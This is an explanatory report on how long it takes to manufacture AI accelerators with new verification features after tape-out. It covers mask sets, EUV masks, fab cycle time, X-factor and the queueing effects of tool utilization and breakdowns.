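# Hot lots, wafer cycle time and the shortest schedule for an urgent AI chip program

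## The steps between a finished design and a working accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Manufacturing one takes months after engineers finish the design. This limits how soon governments could get working chips with new verification features if they urgently wanted them for an international agreement on AI.

Verification features are circuits that let a chip produce evidence of how its owner has used it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, so that a government could check a rival's compliance without taking its models or data. They argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Some versions of the necessary security functions are already common. But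 insecure chips may need replacing, in which case the date an agreement can take effect depends partly on how fast factories can make new ones.

Delay also means that more accelerators ship without new security features, and somebody must later replace, retrofit or monitor them by other means. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding two parts to accelerators: a Guarantee Processor, which checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure, which protects against physical tampering. They wanted both ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and AI developers may still be using that hardware afterwards. They also describe quicker routes, such as new firmware or a device attached to existing hardware, which an urgent program would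 probably try as well. Features built into the chip itself offer the best security but take the longest to arrive, years by published estimates.

Those estimates include design, whereas the clock here starts when the engineers hand over a finished design. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, puts the time to bring a new leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months with a team of hundreds, which presumably includes some manufacturing. But design is also the part of the schedule that AI is changing fastest. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a later version of the agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running trained models, as far as an FPGA (a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture). That is a much smaller job than designing a leading-edge data-centre chip, but it would still be unwise to plan on design staying slow. Faster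 design does not speed up the factory, so as design time shrinks, manufacturing accounts for a larger share of the wait.

### The stages in order

Tape-out, named for the magnetic tape that once carried the data, is the release of the finished design to the manufacturer. The design is now sent as a layout file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. Most accelerator designs go to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that makes chips under contract for firms like Nvidia that own no factories. The foundry checks the file, adjusts the shapes to suit its process, and produces instructions for making masks.

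A mask, also called a reticle, is a patterned plate used as the master copy for one printed pattern. According to *Lithography principles*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the printing machines, the machine projects light through the mask, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the first. For the finest features, the machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which reflects off the mask instead of passing through it. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and a design needs a mask set, meaning the masks for all its patterns. The mask shop makes these very expensive plates from the instructions it receives.

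The plates go to the fab, the factory that processes wafers. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, and each copy of the chip on it is a die. Blank wafers enter the fab in lots, groups that travel together from machine to machine. A lot typically holds 25 wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. For each layer, the fab lays down or modifies a film of material, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, prints the pattern, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, strips the resist, cleans the surface and measures the result. Some layers also need to be bombarded with ions or heated in a furnace. The lot then repeats the process for the next layer. Counts of the steps vary, depending partly on what is counted as a step. Semiconductor Engineering gave 600 to 1,000 or more for advanced logic in 2017, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American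 trade body, gave up to 1,400 in 2021.

Fabricating the wafers for a leading-edge chip takes roughly three to five months. This range rests mainly on the same Semiconductor Industry Association text, republished by EMSNow, which says a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks to make on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Those figures are old by the industry's standards, and leading-edge processes have since grown more complex, but the range still fits with recent reporting. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, from early 2026, gives around four to six months for fabrication and packaging together.

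Finished wafers then go through wafer test, usually inside the fab. Fine probes touch the metal pads on each die, and a computer records which dies work. In an EmbeddedRelated article on manufacturing times, a Microchip application engineer calls the resulting record a wafer map, which the packaging plant uses to identify the dies to throw away. Tested wafers can be stored in what the industry calls a die bank until they are needed.

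A good die still has to be packaged with memory to become an accelerator. The packaging plant saws the wafer apart and joins the logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce on separate lines. This requires advanced packaging, which places the dies and memory very close together on a shared base; TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combine two large compute dies with eight HBM stacks, I-Connect007 reported. When Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first US-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025, its chips still had to travel from Arizona to Taiwan before anyone could use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. A claim that a country or company has "made" an AI chip may refer to only some of these stages, so it is worth checking which ones it covers.

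Next, in final test, the plant powers up each complete package and rejects those that fail. Packaging can damage dies that passed testing on the wafer, and a bad joint or faulty memory stack can ruin a package even if its logic works. In ordinary production, the units that pass ship to customers.

A new design has one more stage, called bring-up, in which engineers get the first chips, or first silicon, running. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), which describes a teaching program modelled on industrial practice, gives the usual order: check power, clock and reset, then connect through a debugging port, then run software on one part of the chip after another. Bring-up ends with a working chip or a list of faults. Some faults can be fixed in software, but others need a respin, which means making at least some new masks, then fabricating and packaging the chip again.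 SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) estimates that a respin takes a few months. A verification feature with a security hole in the hardware would presumably need a respin too.

### What has to happen in sequence

The most rigid part of the schedule is inside the fab. Each layer sits on the one below, so the fab must finish layer 39 before it can print layer 40 on the same wafer. Scheduling researchers model the fab as a production line that every job must pass through many times, and *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026) uses chipmaking, with its dozens of layers, as the main example. A second line of identical machines would double monthly wafer output and shorten the queues, but each wafer would still need the same number of passes.

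The larger stages also mostly follow one another, because wafer test needs wafers, packaging needs tested dies, and bring-up needs at least a few packaged parts. But they can overlap somewhat. The fab starts with the bottom layers and doesn't need the top masks until weeks later, so a customer can release the transistor layers before the wiring layers, and the mask shop can still be making masks when the first wafers start.

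A fab can even start wafers before the design is complete. Reed (2016), writing for the chip vendor Tekmos, describes doing this with gate arrays, chips that share a standard base of transistors and differ only in their last few layers. The fab builds the base early and holds the wafers at the first layer that depends on the customer's design. Reed was selling the method, and a large accelerator has no such generic base. The method would work for an accelerator only if the verification features changed just the upper wiring layers of an existing chip, which rules out a new processor block because it needs its own transistors.

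While the wafers are in the fab, the program can do nearly all of the supporting work, including ordering memory stacks, writing production tests, building circuit boards and preparing firmware. The university course treats much of this as work to think about before tape-out, because the package and the board determine which signals engineers can reach once the chip comes back. Its students also run their designs on FPGAs beforehand, which lets them find some hardware and software faults without waiting for silicon. An urgent program should have all of these items ready when the first dies arrive, because late firmware could waste the days it paid to save in the fab.

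Production can also overlap with bring-up. A buyer who starts wafers for several thousand units before anyone has tested the first sample saves most of the time of a trip through the fab if the design works. If the design has a serious fault, the buyer may have to scrap many of those wafers.

### Waiting and processing

Cycle time is the time from a lot's start in the fab to its finish. It consists of processing time, when machines are working on the lot, and waiting time, which is the rest. Spending more money affects the two very differently. Waiting time is the larger part in most fabs. Wafers spend most of their time there sitting in front of machines, according to the EmbeddedRelated article.

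Processing time depends on physics and chemistry. A film grows at a certain rate, a furnace step takes as long as the reaction takes, and the resist needs a certain dose of light. Engineers shorten these steps over years of development, which is too slow to help a customer with an urgent deadline, even one with a large budget. Such a customer can instead pay the fab to run its wafers as hot lots, which go ahead of ordinary lots at each machine.

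Fabs keep expensive machines busy to recover their cost, so wafers have to queue. According to the EmbeddedRelated article, a fab could easily bring cycle time close to its minimum by lowering its production rate. A government that asks for speed is therefore asking the fab to delay other customers' wafers or make fewer of them, and the premium has to cover that.

The distinction also holds outside the fab, with exceptions. One is mask data preparation, where money can shorten the processing itself. The work is largely computation, so a mask shop can finish it sooner by buying more computers and software licences, until the remaining work can't be divided further.

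An order may also have to wait for a fab slot before manufacturing begins. The Semiconductor Industry Association text adds fab time to packaging and test time and calls the sum the lead time, but an EmbeddedRelated article objects that this is only the cycle time. Lead time runs from order to delivery, so it includes any wait for a slot. That wait is currently long. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers pay for capacity months before manufacturing begins, and that last-minute hot lots carry large premiums and no guarantee. A government's ability to get a slot sooner would depend more on law and diplomacy than on engineering. An estimate that starts at tape-out has to assume that capacity has already been secured.

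### Three finish lines

"How soon could chips exist" has at least three reasonable meanings, and the answers may be years apart.

The first working samples come earliest. These are a few dozen packaged chips that have come through bring-up. They would not regulate anything, but outside experts and suspicious governments need them to start attacking the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that many verification technologies still lack this kind of stress-testing. A single lot would supply plenty of samples.

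The next step is to make the first few thousand accelerators. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so this many would fill one cluster of about the smallest size their rules would cover, enough for a serious pilot. That is still a modest order for a fab. The largest dies measure around 800 square millimetres, and about sixty fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. At two dies per accelerator, each lot yields several hundred accelerators after losses. The order would take five to ten lots, and a fab could plausibly rush that many.

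The last step is to build a fleet large enough that a substantial share of frontier AI work runs on chips with the new features. That probably means hundreds of thousands of units or more. At that scale, the main constraint is the monthly output of the fabs, packaging plants and memory makers rather than the speed of any one lot. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and described the gap between demand and supply as very big. Giving one program priority at that scale would take accelerators away from everyone else who has ordered them. Older chips would also keep running in data centres, and Petrie and Aarne count the time new hardware takes to displace them as part of the delay.

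## Making the mask set

A leading-edge chip needs roughly 70 to 80 masks, and each takes a week or two to make. The fab can start wafers before the set is complete, so the masks usually add less time to the schedule than the full set takes to make.

The mask counts are estimates. When TSMC presented its 5 nm process at a conference in 2019, it said only that the process used about 1.3 times as many mask layers as its 16 nm process. (These names label generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) From this, SemiWiki, a site that covers the industry, estimated 70 masks, about 15 of them for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumed 60 masks for the 16 nm process and estimated 75 to 80 for 5 nm, or 110 or more without EUV. EUV lowers the count because it can print a dense pattern in one pass, while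 older light often needs two or three masks. In a 2026 panel discussion, Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, said that counts had passed 100 in some cases before EUV arrived and that things have improved since. The calculations below use 80 masks.

### From layout to finished plate

On many layers, the features are much smaller than the 193-nanometre wavelength of the light that prints them, so the image blurs. If the mask had exactly the shapes in the layout file, corners would print rounded, lines would come out short, and neighbouring shapes would distort each other. Optical proximity correction (OPC) software compensates by simulating the printed image, comparing it with the layout, moving the edges of the mask shapes, and repeating until the two agree closely enough. It also adds thin bars that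 are too small to print but sharpen the shapes beside them. Inverse lithography takes more computation. It works backwards from the desired wafer pattern to the mask that would produce it, and the resulting mask shapes are often curved.

Mask data preparation then turns the corrected shapes into instructions for the machine that draws them. The software usually breaks complicated outlines into simple pieces, and may adjust them again for errors that mask making itself introduces, such as those from electrons scattering in the plate. The files can run to terabytes.

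The mask shop then takes a blank, a very flat six-inch plate with a light-blocking film and an electron-sensitive resist on top, and an electron beam draws the pattern at four times its final size. Older mask writers draw one shape at a time, so a complicated mask takes longer. Multi-beam writers use many beams at once. IMS Nanofabrication's first had 262,144, and Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 that it could write an optical mask in 10 hours, compared with 30 for a conventional writer. Fujimura pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges Mount For Photomasks* that, for a given resist, multi-beam writing takes the same time however many shapes the mask contains. In the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey of mask makers, the average multi-beam write time was 12.14 hours.

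After writing, the shop develops the resist, etches the film through the openings, strips the remaining resist and cleans the plate. It measures the widths and positions of the features, then inspects the plate for defects, which takes much of the time.

A mask defect is much worse than a wafer defect because the scanner copies it at every exposure. A large accelerator die takes up most of the area that one mask can print, so a single defect could ruin every die on every wafer. The shop scans the whole plate, works out which flagged spots are real defects, repairs those by removing surplus material or adding what is missing, and checks the repairs. Some plates go through this loop more than once. In another 2026 panel, Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, lithography consultant Harry Levinson called inspection and repair the biggest technical bottleneck.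 Nine years earlier the main bottleneck was mask writing, but multi-beam machines have since eased that.

They haven't removed the problem, though. The eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry group that promotes electron-beam technology, asked people from 51 companies where investment at the leading edge should go in 2026. They ranked mask writing first, closely followed by inspection and repair.

The shop then usually fits a pellicle, a thin transparent film stretched on a frame just above the pattern. Dust that lands on the film is out of focus and doesn't print. After a final inspection, the mask goes to the fab. The trip may be short, since large chipmakers often run their own mask shops, and TSMC develops mask technology alongside its manufacturing processes.

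### What is different about EUV masks

Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror. Its blank is coated with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon that reflect the light, and the patterned absorber sits on top. A tiny bump or pit buried in those layers can spoil the image, and the mask shop can't remove it without damaging the mirror. Glen Scheid, an operations manager at the memory maker Micron, explained in the panel on new mask challenges that the shop has to find and characterise the defects in each blank so that it can avoid them when it places the pattern. This inspection happens before work on the order can begin. It doesn't depend on the chip design, however, so a shop expecting an urgent order could presumably keep a stock of blanks it has already mapped.

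EUV masks also involve more data. Fujimura says in Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Mask Gaps And Issues* that every EUV mask is a full-sized job for data preparation, so the software gains less from processing a repeated block once and reusing the result. Writing is slow because such fine features need a less sensitive resist, which takes more electrons to expose. Inspection is harder because the best tools use EUV light and are expensive.

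Light has to cross the mask's pellicle twice, on the way to the mirror and on the way back, so a pellicle that transmits 90% of the light on each pass loses about 20% of it overall. Ezequiel Russell, Micron's senior director of mask technology, said in a 2025 panel, Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, that Micron considers this loss too great and goes without pellicles. Instead, it cleans its masks more often and keeps duplicates so that the scanners can continue working in the meantime. But Micron makes memory chips, which have spare cells to replace bad ones, and Levinson thought that the maker of an 800-square-millimetre GPU would probably want a pellicle. Fujimura added that EUV pellicles might need replacing as often as once a week, with an inspection each time.

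Masks still need work after delivery, such as cleaning or a new pellicle. If an urgent lot reaches a layer while that layer's only mask is away for this work, the lot stops, whatever its priority. Duplicates of the EUV masks would reduce this risk and would be cheap by the standards of such a program.

Masks will change again with high-NA EUV, the next generation of scanners. It prints finer features but needs two of today's masks to cover a full-sized field. TSMC (2026) plans to use high-NA EUV in volume production from 2030. It also wants to have a pilot line for larger, 12-inch masks by 2031, together with the scanner maker ASML. A program that tapes out at TSMC in the next year or two can ignore both changes.

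### How long a mask takes

A mask's turnaround time is the time its maker takes to produce and ship it. Most of the public figures are old and come from the eBeam Initiative's surveys. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering reported survey averages of 7.28 days for a 28 nm mask, 12.82 days for the 20 and 16 nm generation, and 8.67 days at 14 nm, with 9.52 days expected at 10 and 7 nm. The eBeam Initiative (2018) found no progress on leading-edge turnaround the following year, and data preparation and write times both rose. By 2019 the average for masks between 7 and 11 nm was 11 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*.

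Eleven days is a reasonable figure for an advanced mask but probably low for an EUV mask. Only 2,789 of the nearly 600,000 masks in the 2019 survey were EUV. In a 2022 survey covered by Semiconductor Digest, 70% of respondents expected that EUV masks in 2024 would still take longer than the best conventional masks did in 2022, and Scheid said in 2026 that EUV masks do take longer. Published measurements from the last few years are hard to find, and the initiative's more recent surveys mostly collect opinions and predictions from prominent people in the industry.

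Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, an article on the 2017 results, put the yield of EUV masks, the share that come out usable, at 64.3%. By the 2020 survey it had reached 91%, and it may be higher now. Even 91% causes trouble when a chip needs many masks and can't do without any of them. With 15 EUV masks and independent failures, the chance that all of them succeed at the first attempt is 0.91 to the power of 15, or about 24%, so about three programs in four would have to remake at least one. *Reticles, write time, and the need for speed* (Ackmann, Litt and Ning, 2014) makes the general point that yield can matter more than raw speed for delivery, because a failed mask has to be rewritten. Repair still lets a shop send only good masks to the fab.

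An urgent buyer could pay for two copies of each EUV mask from the start. The chance of both copies of a given mask failing would be less than 1%, and the chance of having to remake any of the 15 masks would fall from 76% to about 11%. This again assumes independent failures, which isn't quite right, since a pattern that is hard to make is hard both times.

### Paying for speed

Many mask buyers now worry more about time than money, according to Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics. He was talking about complex optical masks as well as EUV ones, in the 2025 panel that discussed pellicles. In a later part of the same discussion, Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, he said his customers talk more about speed than about the sticker price. Photronics sells masks, so it has some interest in customers caring less about price,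 and the other panellists were less sure. Levinson and Russell both named cost as the big issue with EUV. But by 2026, Scheid was warning that late EUV masks can severely delay the final product, and Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys said the industry was running into a limit on turnaround time rather than on data size.

Speed is easy to justify for an AI accelerator. Levinson relayed a point from Moshe Preil of the optics maker Zeiss that a mask set costing $10 million to $20 million is a minor added expense when the design of a complex logic chip may have cost hundreds of millions. A government that urgently wants verification features would care even less about the price.

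An urgent program could, for example, pay for priority. Writing a mask took about 12 hours on average in 2020, while making a whole mask took around 11 days in 2019. Etching, inspection and repair fill part of the difference, but plates must spend some of it waiting for machines, and a rushed plate can skip most of that wait. A rushed EUV mask might plausibly take a week, but this is a guess because mask makers don't seem to publish turnaround times for rush orders at the leading edge.

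The buyer can also pay for more machines to work at the same time. At 12 hours per mask, one multi-beam writer running around the clock would need 40 days to write a set of 80, and two would need 20. In practice a shop wouldn't use its best writer for every mask, since many of the 80 print fairly coarse features that older machines can handle. However, Ackmann and colleagues noted that when several masks together print one dense layer, the shop may have to write them one after another on the same machine so that their patterns line up.

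Spare mask-making capacity may be harder to find. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that AI demand and tight capacity are pushing memory makers to send more of their conventional masks to independent shops such as Tekscend in Japan, while they keep the most advanced EUV masks in-house. If foundries do the same, a rushed set of leading-edge masks would depend mainly on the foundry's own mask shop, and an outside shop could help only with the easier layers.

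AI might shorten inspection, where much of the work is deciding which of a huge number of flagged spots would harm the chip. That looks like a good task for machine learning. In *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, Sayan, Rodriguez and other engineers at Intel's mask operation envisage an autonomous mask shop with faster cycle times. Actual use was more modest in early 2026. Tekscend's chief operating officer said the company used AI for production control and was still evaluating it for classifying defects, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026).

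### Why 40 times faster computing doesn't mean 40 times faster masks

In March 2024, NVIDIA (2024) announced that TSMC and Synopsys were putting its cuLitho software into production, and that the software sped up computational lithography by 40 to 60 times. In tests on shared workflows, the companies measured speedups of 45 times for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges. NVIDIA also said that a generative AI method doubles the speed of OPC on top of that gain, by making a good first guess at the corrected mask that conventional software then completes.

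These factors apply only to the correction step, where software calculates what shapes the mask should have, and not to writing, etching, inspecting or repairing the mask. How much time the schedule saves therefore depends on how long correction took before. NVIDIA puts the computing for a typical mask set at 30 million CPU hours or more. As a rough estimate, if a foundry gave one design 40,000 CPUs and the work divided perfectly, correction would take 750 hours, or about 31 days. At 45 times the speed, it would take 17 hours. If the shop corrects the whole set first and then needs 40 days to make the masks, the total falls from 71 days to a little under 41, which is 1.7 times faster, and even infinitely fast computers couldn't reduce it below 40 days.

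A month is a big saving for a foundry that doesn't yet have this software. TSMC began using it in 2024, so its current schedules presumably already include any time saved, and subtracting the month from an urgent program's schedule would count it twice. TSMC may also have used some of the gain to make more elaborate corrections, which print better, rather than to deliver earlier.

The mask shop must still do its own computing to prepare the data for the mask writer, but that wasn't the main delay in 2017. Naoya Hayashi of the mask maker Dai Nippon Printing told Semiconductor Engineering that turnaround was growing because of writing, inspection and verification. However, Scheid warned in 2026 that using curved shapes across a whole chip could make the data the bottleneck.

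### Starting wafers before the set is complete

The fab can start wafers with only the first masks, as long as each later mask is ready by the time the lot reaches its layer.

This gives a simple rule. Number the masks in the order the fab needs them, and let mask $k$ be ready on day $R_k$. Suppose the lot advances one layer every $d$ days, a pace that depends on the fab. A lot that starts on day $S$ has $k-1$ layers to finish before it needs mask $k$, so it gets there on day $S + (k-1)d$. To avoid waiting, that day must be no earlier than $R_k$ for every mask in the set. The earliest start that works is therefore

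$$S = \max_k \left[ R_k - (k-1)d \right]$$

If a set of 80 masks arrives in the right order at two a day, mask $k$ is ready on day $k/2$ and the last one on day 40. Day 0 is when deliveries begin, some time after tape-out.

| Days per layer | Time in the fab | Earliest start without waiting | Lot finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 120 days | day 0.5 | about day 120 |
| 0.75 | 60 days | day 0.5 | about day 60 |
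| 0.3 | 24 days | day 16.3 | about day 40 |

At 1.5 or 0.75 days per layer, the lot can start when the first mask arrives and never has to wait for another. At 0.3 days per layer, it would have to wait a total of about 16 days for masks. The fab can delay the start by that long or start at once and let the wafers wait along the way, and the lot finishes around day 40 in both cases. At half a day per layer, the lot uses masks as fast as the shop delivers them, so a faster fab would not finish the lot any sooner unless the mask shop sped up too. In this example, four masks a day would remove the wait even at 0.3 days per layer.

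Suppose that mask 10 fails and takes another 11 days to remake, so it arrives on day 16 instead of day 5. A lot that started with the first mask and moves at 0.75 days per layer reaches layer 10 just after day 7, then waits almost nine days. If mask 60 fails instead and also takes another 11 days, it arrives on day 41, before the lot needs it on about day 45. A failure is therefore much more damaging in an early mask, and some of the difficult masks are needed early. TSMC's 5 nm process, for example, uses EUV to pattern the transistor gates, which are near the bottom of the chip. An urgent program should have the mask shop start with the difficult early masks and make the duplicates of those masks, even if this delays the easier masks for the upper wiring.

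For a fab running at roughly normal speed, the delay that matters is the time from tape-out to the first few masks. The foundry can correct the bottom layers first, which should take a day or two with enough computers. An ordinary advanced mask then takes about 11 days to make, and an EUV mask somewhat longer, so wafers could start around two weeks after tape-out if the early masks pass inspection. If the first chips have a fault that requires changed masks, the program would face a similar wait again.

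## Why a wafer spends months in the fab

By common estimates, a leading-edge lot spends about a third of its time in the fab being processed and two thirds waiting for tools. Both parts are long because the lot repeats similar steps for each of about 80 mask layers, on tools it shares with thousands of other lots.

### One layer, step by step

To make a layer of wiring, the fab's control software first sends the lot's 25 wafers to a deposition tool in a sealed carrier that travels on an overhead rail. A robot passes the wafers through a load lock, a small airlock that protects the vacuum inside the tool, and the tool covers each wafer with an insulating film. Lithography tools then coat the wafers with resist, print the pattern and wash away the resist where the film will be etched. The fab measures the pattern before etching because it can't undo an etch, but it can still strip the resist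 and print the layer again if the lines are out of place or the wrong width.

If the pattern is good, the lot goes on to etching, stripping and cleaning. The fab then fills the etched trenches with metal, polishes the surface flat and measures again. According to EmbeddedRelated, each level of wiring in a modern process needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections to other levels, so the lot goes through printing and etching at least twice per level.

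A 25-wafer lot takes much longer to get through a tool than the tool's hourly output suggests. Engineers replying to jms_embedded's *Durations of process steps*, a thread on the SemiWiki forum, put exposure tools at more than 250 wafers an hour, polishers at 60 to 80, and some ion implanters at up to 500. A busy tool running at 250 an hour turns out 25 wafers every six minutes. A second thread, jms_embedded's *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time*, quotes Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley on the difference between this rate and the time a lot spends in the tool. A wafer may spend one minute under the scanner, but 45 minutes can pass between the start of the lot and when a robot can take it away, because no wafer leaves until all of them have finished.

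Some steps are slow in themselves. A furnace step can take up to twelve hours, though the furnace may process eight lots at once (Chance and Robinson, 2000, *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples*).

Tools cost too much for a fab to buy a separate set for every layer. SemiAnalysis priced a single EUV scanner at $150 million in *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* (October 2021). Each lot therefore returns to the same groups of tools dozens of times. On each visit, it may share those tools with lots of the same design that are thirty layers ahead or behind, and with lots for other products. Keith, Anvar and Arturo write in *Comparison Study to Evaluate the Relationship Between Equipment Uptime Variability Metrics* (2024) that a large fab can have 1,000 or more tools and that a typical wafer travels several miles.

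Sharing tools adds time even when nothing goes wrong. Some ion implanters need a new setup when the next lot has a different recipe, and scanners need a different mask. One participant in the second SemiWiki thread had heard that fabs sometimes change masks only once per 100 wafers to limit wear. A lot of 25 may then have to wait for three others that need the same mask.

### Days per layer, raw process time and X-factor

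Fabs usually measure their pace in days per mask layer, the cycle time divided by the number of mask layers. Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that the average fab took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. The other figures that EmbeddedRelated collects are mostly higher. Five fabs in a Berkeley study took 1.4 to 2.8 days in 1999 and 2000, a 2010 survey found 2.5 days for fabs using 300-millimetre wafers, and a Qualcomm engineer gave 1.5 to 2 days in 2019.

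These figures come from different kinds of fab, but they don't suggest that the pace per layer has improved much since 2000. Leading-edge cycle times have grown mainly because chips have many more layers. The MOS 6502, a popular microprocessor of 1975, needed only seven masks.

The 80 layers in the earlier mask example take 120 days at an average of 1.5 days per layer. The lot won't advance evenly, because the layers that form the transistors often need ion implantation and long heating steps, while the wiring layers above them need no implantation.

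Raw process time is how long the lot would take if it never had to wait for a tool. The X-factor is the ratio between the actual time and this minimum:

$$\text{X-factor} = \frac{\text{cycle time}}{\text{raw process time}}$$

One engineer who replied to jms_embedded put the average X-factor at 2.5 to 3.5. For a cycle time of 120 days, that range implies a raw process time of about 34 to 48 days, or 40 days at an X-factor of 3. These numbers are for a full lot of 25 wafers.

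Forty days of processing is 960 hours. Spread over at least 1,000 steps, that is a little under an hour per step, which is plausible if one pass through lithography takes 45 minutes. The lot spends the other 80 days waiting, an average of about two hours per step, so the delay can add up without a long wait at any one step.

Raw process time includes the time a wafer spends waiting for the rest of its lot. In the second SemiWiki thread, a participant estimated that a wafer spends less than 5% of its cycle time actually being processed, which would be under six days out of 120. The 40-day figure also counts the waiting, so it isn't a physical limit. Smaller lots would take less time at most tools, as would wafers that moved on without waiting for the others.

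Leading-edge fabs don't publish their X-factors, but *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 22 lots that ran on an older 200-millimetre line at Seagate, the hard-drive maker, in the summer of 2025. Processing accounted for 20.2% of the cycle time, which implies an X-factor of about 5. The lots spent another 28.8% waiting in racks and queues. The remaining 51% included transport, loading, rework, and holds, when a lot stops until someone clears it to continue.

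A sample of 22 lots from an older line can't give the right percentages for a TSMC fab. It is still a reason not to treat all lost time as queueing, because shorter queues don't help lots that are on hold after a measurement looked wrong.

### Why queues grow as tools approach full use

If every lot took exactly 15 minutes on a tool, and a new lot arrived exactly every 15 minutes, the tool would always be busy and no lot would wait. Chance and Robinson start from this case and then let the process time vary between 10 and 20 minutes. A lot that takes 20 minutes makes the next one wait for five, while a lot that takes 10 leaves the tool idle for five because the next lot hasn't arrived. Slow lots cause delays that fast lots don't cancel, so the queue keeps growing unless the tool has spare time to catch up.

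In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait at a single tool:

$$W \approx \left(\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}\right)\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)t$$

Here $W$ is the average time a lot waits before the tool starts on it, $t$ is the mean process time, and $\rho$ is utilization, the share of the tool's available time spent processing wafers. The two $c$ terms measure variability. $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its mean, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for process times. If both are zero, lots don't wait, as in the example with exact 15-minute intervals. If both are 1, which is high variability, the first bracket equals 1 and the wait depends only on utilization and process time.

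With both terms at 1, a lot waits 4 process times at 80% utilization, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a lot therefore waits 19 hours for a one-hour step. Raising utilization from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to a tool's output but more than doubles the wait. Lowering it from 95% to 80% cuts output by 16% and the wait by almost four fifths.

A fab in which every step had a wait of 9 process times would have an X-factor of 10, and real fabs do much better than that. One reason is that most tools work in groups. Keith and colleagues also give a version of the formula for $m$ identical tools that share one queue:

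$$W \approx \left(\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}\right)\left(\frac{\rho^{\sqrt{2(m+1)}-1}}{m(1-\rho)}\right)t$$

With one tool, this is the same as Kingman's formula. With ten tools and both variability terms still at 1, the waits are far shorter:

| Utilization | Wait for one tool | Wait for a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 process times | 0.2 process times |
| 90% | 9 process times | 0.7 process times |
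| 95% | 19 process times | 1.7 process times |

A lot that arrives at a group of ten tools has to wait only if all ten are busy, and then one will soon be free. Queues are therefore likely to be longest, relative to process time, at steps that only one or two tools in a fab can do. Very large fabs have more tools of each kind, so a new or small fab would have longer queues at the same utilization.

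Neither formula describes a fab exactly. Rahman and colleagues object that such approximations need independent arrivals and stable conditions, whereas lots in a fab arrive in clumps and keep returning to the same tools. However, the 1988 study *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* found that a simple queueing model predicted a working fab's performance to within about 10%, though fabs were much simpler then. The formulas are probably better for showing how steeply waits rise than for predicting the wait at a given tool in a modern fab.

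### Breakdowns, batches and maintenance

Fab tools stop often. Keith and colleagues, of the toolmaker Applied Materials, describe equipment that is down at least 15% of the time. Many of the stoppages are minor. One engineer on the SemiWiki forum wrote that because tools have to be so precise, they don't break but "simply sneeze a little, and you have to intervene".

The pattern of stoppages matters as much as the total time they take up. Keith and colleagues simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 tools that took about an hour per lot. The tools were always down 15% of the time and processing about 80%, leaving about 5% spare, but the pattern of breakdowns varied. In the mildest pattern, a tool failed about every two days and took 8 hours to repair. In the worst, it failed every 15 days and took about two and a half days.

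| Tools in the group | X-factor with short, frequent breakdowns | X-factor with long, rare breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 6.1 |

With five tools, the long breakdowns made the cycle time four times as long, although the average availability was the same. When two of the five tools are down for days, the other three can't keep up, and the queue takes a long time to clear afterwards. Keith and colleagues meant the long breakdowns as an extreme case, but they say such breakdowns are occasionally seen with new tools on leading-edge processes, which an AI accelerator would use.

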